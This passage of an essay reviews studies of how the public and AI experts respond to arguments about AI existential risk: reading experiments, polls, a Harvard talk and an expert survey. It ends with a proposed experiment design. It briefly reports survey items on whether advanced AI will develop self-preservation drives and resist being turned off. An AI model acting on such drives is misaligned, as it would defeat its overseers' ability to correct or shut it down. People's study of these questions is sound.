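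Skill at short forecasts may not carry over to long ones either. Most research on superforecasters concerns political questions that are settled within two years, and in one large project the average question stayed open for 214 days. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies for long-term outcomes are hard to find.

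Faster progress should still matter more to some sceptics than to others. James said in 2023 that his view of the risk would be very different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, because he expected powerful AI to take a long time to arrive, then to go wrong, and then to kill everyone. If powerful AI is arriving decades earlier than he expected, he has good reason to raise his estimate for this century. A sceptic who thinks that no AI could kill everyone has much less reason to do so.

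## How lay and expert audiences respond to AI-risk arguments

The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's second project spent a median of 80 hours on AI risk and hardly changed their estimates. Most people only read an article or go to a talk, and several researchers have recorded the views of such people before and after.

### What one essay or one talk changes

Scott Alexander's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) reports an experiment he ran that year on about 3,000 readers of his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex. The last digit of each reader's date of birth decided which of five essays they read. Four argued that AI could be dangerous, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a simulation. Alexander removed the authors' names from the essays.

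Participants' average concern about AI rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale, and about two thirds of the effect remained a month later. Together, the AI essays raised concern significantly more than the placebo, though none did significantly better than another. Birth dates determined what each participant read, so the effect can't be explained by worried people choosing the AI essays. One reader objected that participants could tell which essays were meant to persuade them, and may have raised their ratings out of politeness.

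Alexander also asked how likely people thought each step of the argument was, again on a ten-point scale:

| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI arrives before 2100 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| It becomes superintelligent within 30 years | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| It becomes superintelligent within one year | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Superintelligent AI turns hostile | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Hostile superintelligence defeats humans | 6.8 | 7.1 |

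Readers doubted the early date and the one-year jump most, and the argument needs neither. The essays stressed different steps, but Alexander found little sign that an essay was more persuasive about the steps it stressed. He suggests that people who became more worried may have raised their ratings for every step, though the data were too noisy to tell. If he is right, they were partly judging the steps by the conclusion. We also can't check whether readers discounted the conclusion for the number of steps, because their final rating was of how concerned they were, and a person can be very concerned about a 5% risk.

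*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a 2024 poll of members of the American public by the research group AI Impacts. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI, if developed, will cause human extinction or a severe loss of human power, then read one short argument and estimated again. In the main poll, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If about 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 15.

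An earlier round of the poll had the opposite result, with 21 people lowering their estimates and seven raising them. In that round, AI Impacts had listed counterarguments below each argument, without replies. The same argument can therefore seem to raise or lower people's estimates, depending on what is presented with it.

The poll also included a fake argument. AI Impacts introduced it as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It did badly at raising participants' estimates, yet they rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments. People who call an argument compelling may only mean that it was clear or that they agreed with it.

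### The Harvard audience

A talk at Harvard in March 2026 had a larger effect. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then spent 35 minutes responding to objections from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that, among the 89 people who filled in a survey both before and after, the average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similar rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

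| Had heard of the arguments before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing before and also moved up.

The experts had probably met the case before, like Ana's friend, who had already seen the builder's diary, so even a good case should not have moved them much. Their response therefore doesn't show that the argument works only on people who don't know enough to resist it. Their downward shift amounts to two people, and Kestin and Soares treat it as weak evidence.

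The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of spending an hour with a confident speaker and a sympathetic crowd. The speaker also co-authored the study. The survey's anonymity reduced the pressure to please him but didn't remove it. People reported their prior familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just learned a lot might have looked back and decided they had known only "a little", which would by itself create a link between low familiarity and a large shift.

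Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in a 2024 survey. We can't learn much about how a doubtful listener reacts to a strange argument from people who already put the danger at 50%.

The wording of the main question raised their estimates too. Their answers had to assume that AI companies would go ahead "largely unimpeded by external intervention". That excludes the possibility that governments notice the danger and stop it, which was one of the main reasons the superforecasters who answered Carlsmith's questions gave low estimates. Someone who expected governments to step in could consistently answer 50% here and put the overall risk at 10%.

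### Answers that depend on the format

In a poll by AI Impacts, some people typed their estimates, some used a slider, and some chose from buttons marked with ranges. People with buttons gave substantially lower estimates before they had read anything. Nathan Young, who helped run the poll, suspects that buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. People with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, perhaps because it is hard to set a slider to the same spot twice.

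Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out a much larger effect in the Institute's survey of the public. The survey asked 912 college graduates for the chance, as a percentage, that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and their median estimate was 2%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw examples of improbable events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then gave their estimate by completing the phrase "1 in X". The median was 1 in 30 million. The change of format lowered the median estimate by a factor of 600,000.

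The examples may have pulled the second set of answers down, but the percentage format isn't neutral either, because it encourages people to choose a whole number between 1 and 99. One reader proposed testing whether the examples or the format matters more by showing some people the improbable examples as percentages, and having others answer in the form "1 in X" after seeing ordinary examples, such as the 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

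One of the Institute's employees thought the format had probably affected the tournament's experts and superforecasters less, because they were used to probabilities and many of the experts already had views on the subject. Another reader replied that an effect a thousand times smaller would still matter a lot. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Institute's research director, says that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

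We can't measure a discount accurately if people's credences change this much with the question. Many members of the public probably have no settled credence about extinction. Comparing the same people's answers before and after an argument, using the same format, is safer, but changes in percentage points can still mislead. The Harvard audience's average rose by six points, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3. The same change in odds would raise an estimate of 0.1% only to 0.13%, and most surveys would record no change.

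### What AI experts know and believe

People who build AI might find the premises less strange. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience of machine learning, most of them academics. About one in ten of the 1,090 people he e-mailed replied, and those with strong views about AI safety may have been more willing to answer.

Field found that experts' beliefs about AI tend to form two clusters. Some experts see AI as a controllable tool, and tend to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Others see AI as an agent that people may be unable to control, and expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. But the clusters come from correlations between answers, which don't show that experts form two separate camps,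 and many could hold views somewhere in between.

The least concerned experts also tended to know least about AI safety. Field asked about *instrumental convergence*, the idea that intelligent systems will tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goals are. Experts who were more familiar with the term tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers, though Field calls the link between familiarity and concern strong.

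Much of the correlation between knowing AI safety vocabulary and worrying about AI risk may come from a few safety researchers, who knew the vocabulary well and were far more worried than the other respondents. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement with "catastrophic risks are overstated" was 1.6, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. The averages for safety researchers are all consistent with a group of seven people, most of whom Field reached through the fellowship that funded the survey.

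Field's figures for familiarity also conflict. In his abstract, Field writes that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence. But in his results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The other 37% knew at least a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it. The exact share can't be calculated because the 63% combines people who had heard the term with people who hadn't.

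People can be unfamiliar with a term without finding the idea strange. Most of the experts knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", but many apparently accepted something close to it, since 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AI.

The experts were less hostile overall than their division into two clusters suggests. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. Those shares add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements. The two statements are consistent, because someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still think researchers should be concerned about it.

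### Reading and talking to experts

Field's survey included a small randomised experiment. Each expert read one of four short texts: a piece by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher; an older warning about technology by Bill Joy; Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future; or, as a baseline, a *WIRED* article about preventing misuse of AI. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the differences between the texts were not statistically significant.

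Field thinks this resistance supports the idea that the experts hold stable worldviews, and that they may have been defensive. However, only 87 people got past this part of the survey, or about 22 per text, and with groups that small he could easily have missed a moderate effect. The experts also had at most a few minutes with each text. Their published comments object to particular steps and the evidence for them, and don't mention the number of premises. Two of them criticized the habit of extending a trend line into the future, and one complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

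Field based his list of beliefs on objections that AI researchers raised in interviews with Vael Gates in early 2022. Gates spoke to 97 researchers, usually for 40 to 60 minutes, and presented the case one claim at a time. They were divided about whether highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and whether this would be dangerous. Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. The interviews may not have been more persuasive than Field's reading task, even though this result sounds far more impressive, because the researchers were describing their own change of mind, there was no control group, and "a lasting effect" need not mean more concern.

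Researchers who accepted Gates's arguments usually also expected someone to build AGI eventually. But the arguments were about what such systems would do if they existed, so a person could accept them and still think nobody will ever build AGI. Some people may let doubt about one premise make them doubt the next, and a longer argument gives them more chances to do this. The interviews can't show that this happened, though, since people who are generally confident in AI's future might find both claims more plausible.

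### Two readings of familiarity

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research on AI safety, more than from disagreeing with its premises. This could mean that people who learn the argument tend to be persuaded by it, in which case teaching sceptics would make them more concerned. Alternatively, people who are already persuaded may go on to learn more, since someone who thinks AI might kill everyone has a strong reason to read about it, while someone who finds the idea silly will soon stop reading.

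The second process can produce a strong link between reading and worry even if reading never changes anyone's mind. Suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers are worried about AI after hearing about the danger in passing. If 60% of the worried researchers and 15% of the others read further, there will be 120 readers from each group. Half of the readers will then be worried, compared with about 11% of the non-readers. A survey taken afterwards would give the same results if the 240 readers had been chosen at random and reading had raised the share of them who were worried from 11% to 50%.

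Alexander found a correlation of 0.47 between knowing about AI risk and thinking it important, which he explained by saying that people probably study it because they think it matters. But his experiment also provides some evidence that learning about AI risk raises concern, since the essays made people more concerned than the placebo did. Readers with only a little familiarity moved by 0.8 points, not clearly more than the average of 0.5. Both explanations could easily be true, and an outside cause could add to the correlation. For example, a job in AI safety teaches people the vocabulary and surrounds them with worried colleagues.

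At Harvard, there was no significant link between familiarity with AI risk and concern about it before the talk. One possible reason is that people who know little about the subject probably wouldn't spend an evening on it unless they were already worried. After the talk, the people who knew least gave the highest estimates.

If learning about the arguments persuades people, part of the sceptics' doubt is an unfamiliarity discount that would shrink as they learned more. But if people learn about the arguments because they are already persuaded, the sceptics might read everything and still disagree. Even strong evidence that learning persuades people wouldn't show that it makes them more accurate, because false claims can also be persuasive, as Velikovsky's books were to Alexander for a while.

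### Which causes the studies separate

A person who rejects an argument about AI may be reacting to its length, its strangeness, the speaker or the unpleasantness of its conclusion. None of these studies varied one of the four while holding the others fixed:

| Study | Number of premises | Unfamiliarity | Trust in the speaker | Dislike of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex | People rated each step, but the number didn't vary | People rated their own | Authors' names removed | Not measured |
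| AI Impacts | Varied, along with the content | Not measured | One argument relied on experts | Not measured |
| Field | Not varied separately | People rated their own | Varied, along with the text | Only a related question |
| Kestin and Soares | Not varied | People rated their own, afterwards | One speaker | Not measured |

AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* came closest to varying length, with summaries of two to four statements. The three shortest were among the arguments that raised estimates least, while two of the three most successful had four statements. This is the opposite of what we would expect if readers doubted longer arguments more. But the short summaries also contained less. One consists of the claims that AI will have very large impacts and that large impacts generally raise the chance of large risks, and the reader has to work out why this would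 threaten humanity. AI Impacts had expected two of the three shortest to do badly anyway.

The third of these short arguments, an appeal to expert opinion, did worst of all. This could reflect trust in experts rather than distrust. The argument was that typical experts and forecasters often put the danger at between 0.4% and 5%, while the participants' starting estimates had an average of 24% and a median of 11%. Many people who trusted the experts should therefore have lowered their estimates.

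Field also asked people when they want AGI to be built. Those who wanted it soon rated their agreement with the claim that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI at 3.4 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.8 for those who never wanted it. The first group may be rejecting a conclusion because it would spoil their plans, or they may want AGI soon because they think it will be safe.

### An experiment that could separate them

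Researchers could recruit several thousand adults who have heard little about AI risk, and record their opinions about AI and its dangers at the start. They would then assign people at random on four separate points:

1. Half would read the case for danger in three premises, and half would read the same case in nine. The longer version would split the premises without adding any claim.
2. A week earlier, half would take lessons on the ideas the argument uses, with harmless examples such as chess programs. The others would take equally long lessons on something unrelated.
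3. Half would read the text under the name of a respected scientist with nothing to gain from it, and half under the name of a group that raises money to fight the danger. Both would have to have genuinely endorsed it.
4. Half would learn that the danger has a cheap remedy, and half that the only remedy is a long ban on products they use. Everyone would then estimate the risk *if nobody applies a remedy*, so the cost of the remedy shouldn't affect the answer.

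These choices make 16 groups, but every participant would count in all four comparisons. If people's changes of opinion have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, roughly 800 participants would give a good chance of detecting a three-point effect. Detecting an effect as small as the 1.3 points in the AI Impacts poll would take about 4,200.

Participants should also give a probability for each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true, and say how likely the conclusion is if at least one premise is false. The researchers could then check whether people doubt the conclusion more than their own answers justify. Half the participants should answer in percentages and half in the form "1 in X", to show whether the format affects the results.

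To test the two explanations for the link between familiarity and worry, the researchers would record what people chose to read over the next six months. If the people who took the relevant lessons become more worried by the argument than the others, learning helps to persuade. Persuasion leads to learning if the people who were most worried at the start choose to read the most.

To find out whether the discount is too large, the researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with long arguments about settled questions that participants know nothing about, such as whether each of a hundred old engineering projects finished on time.
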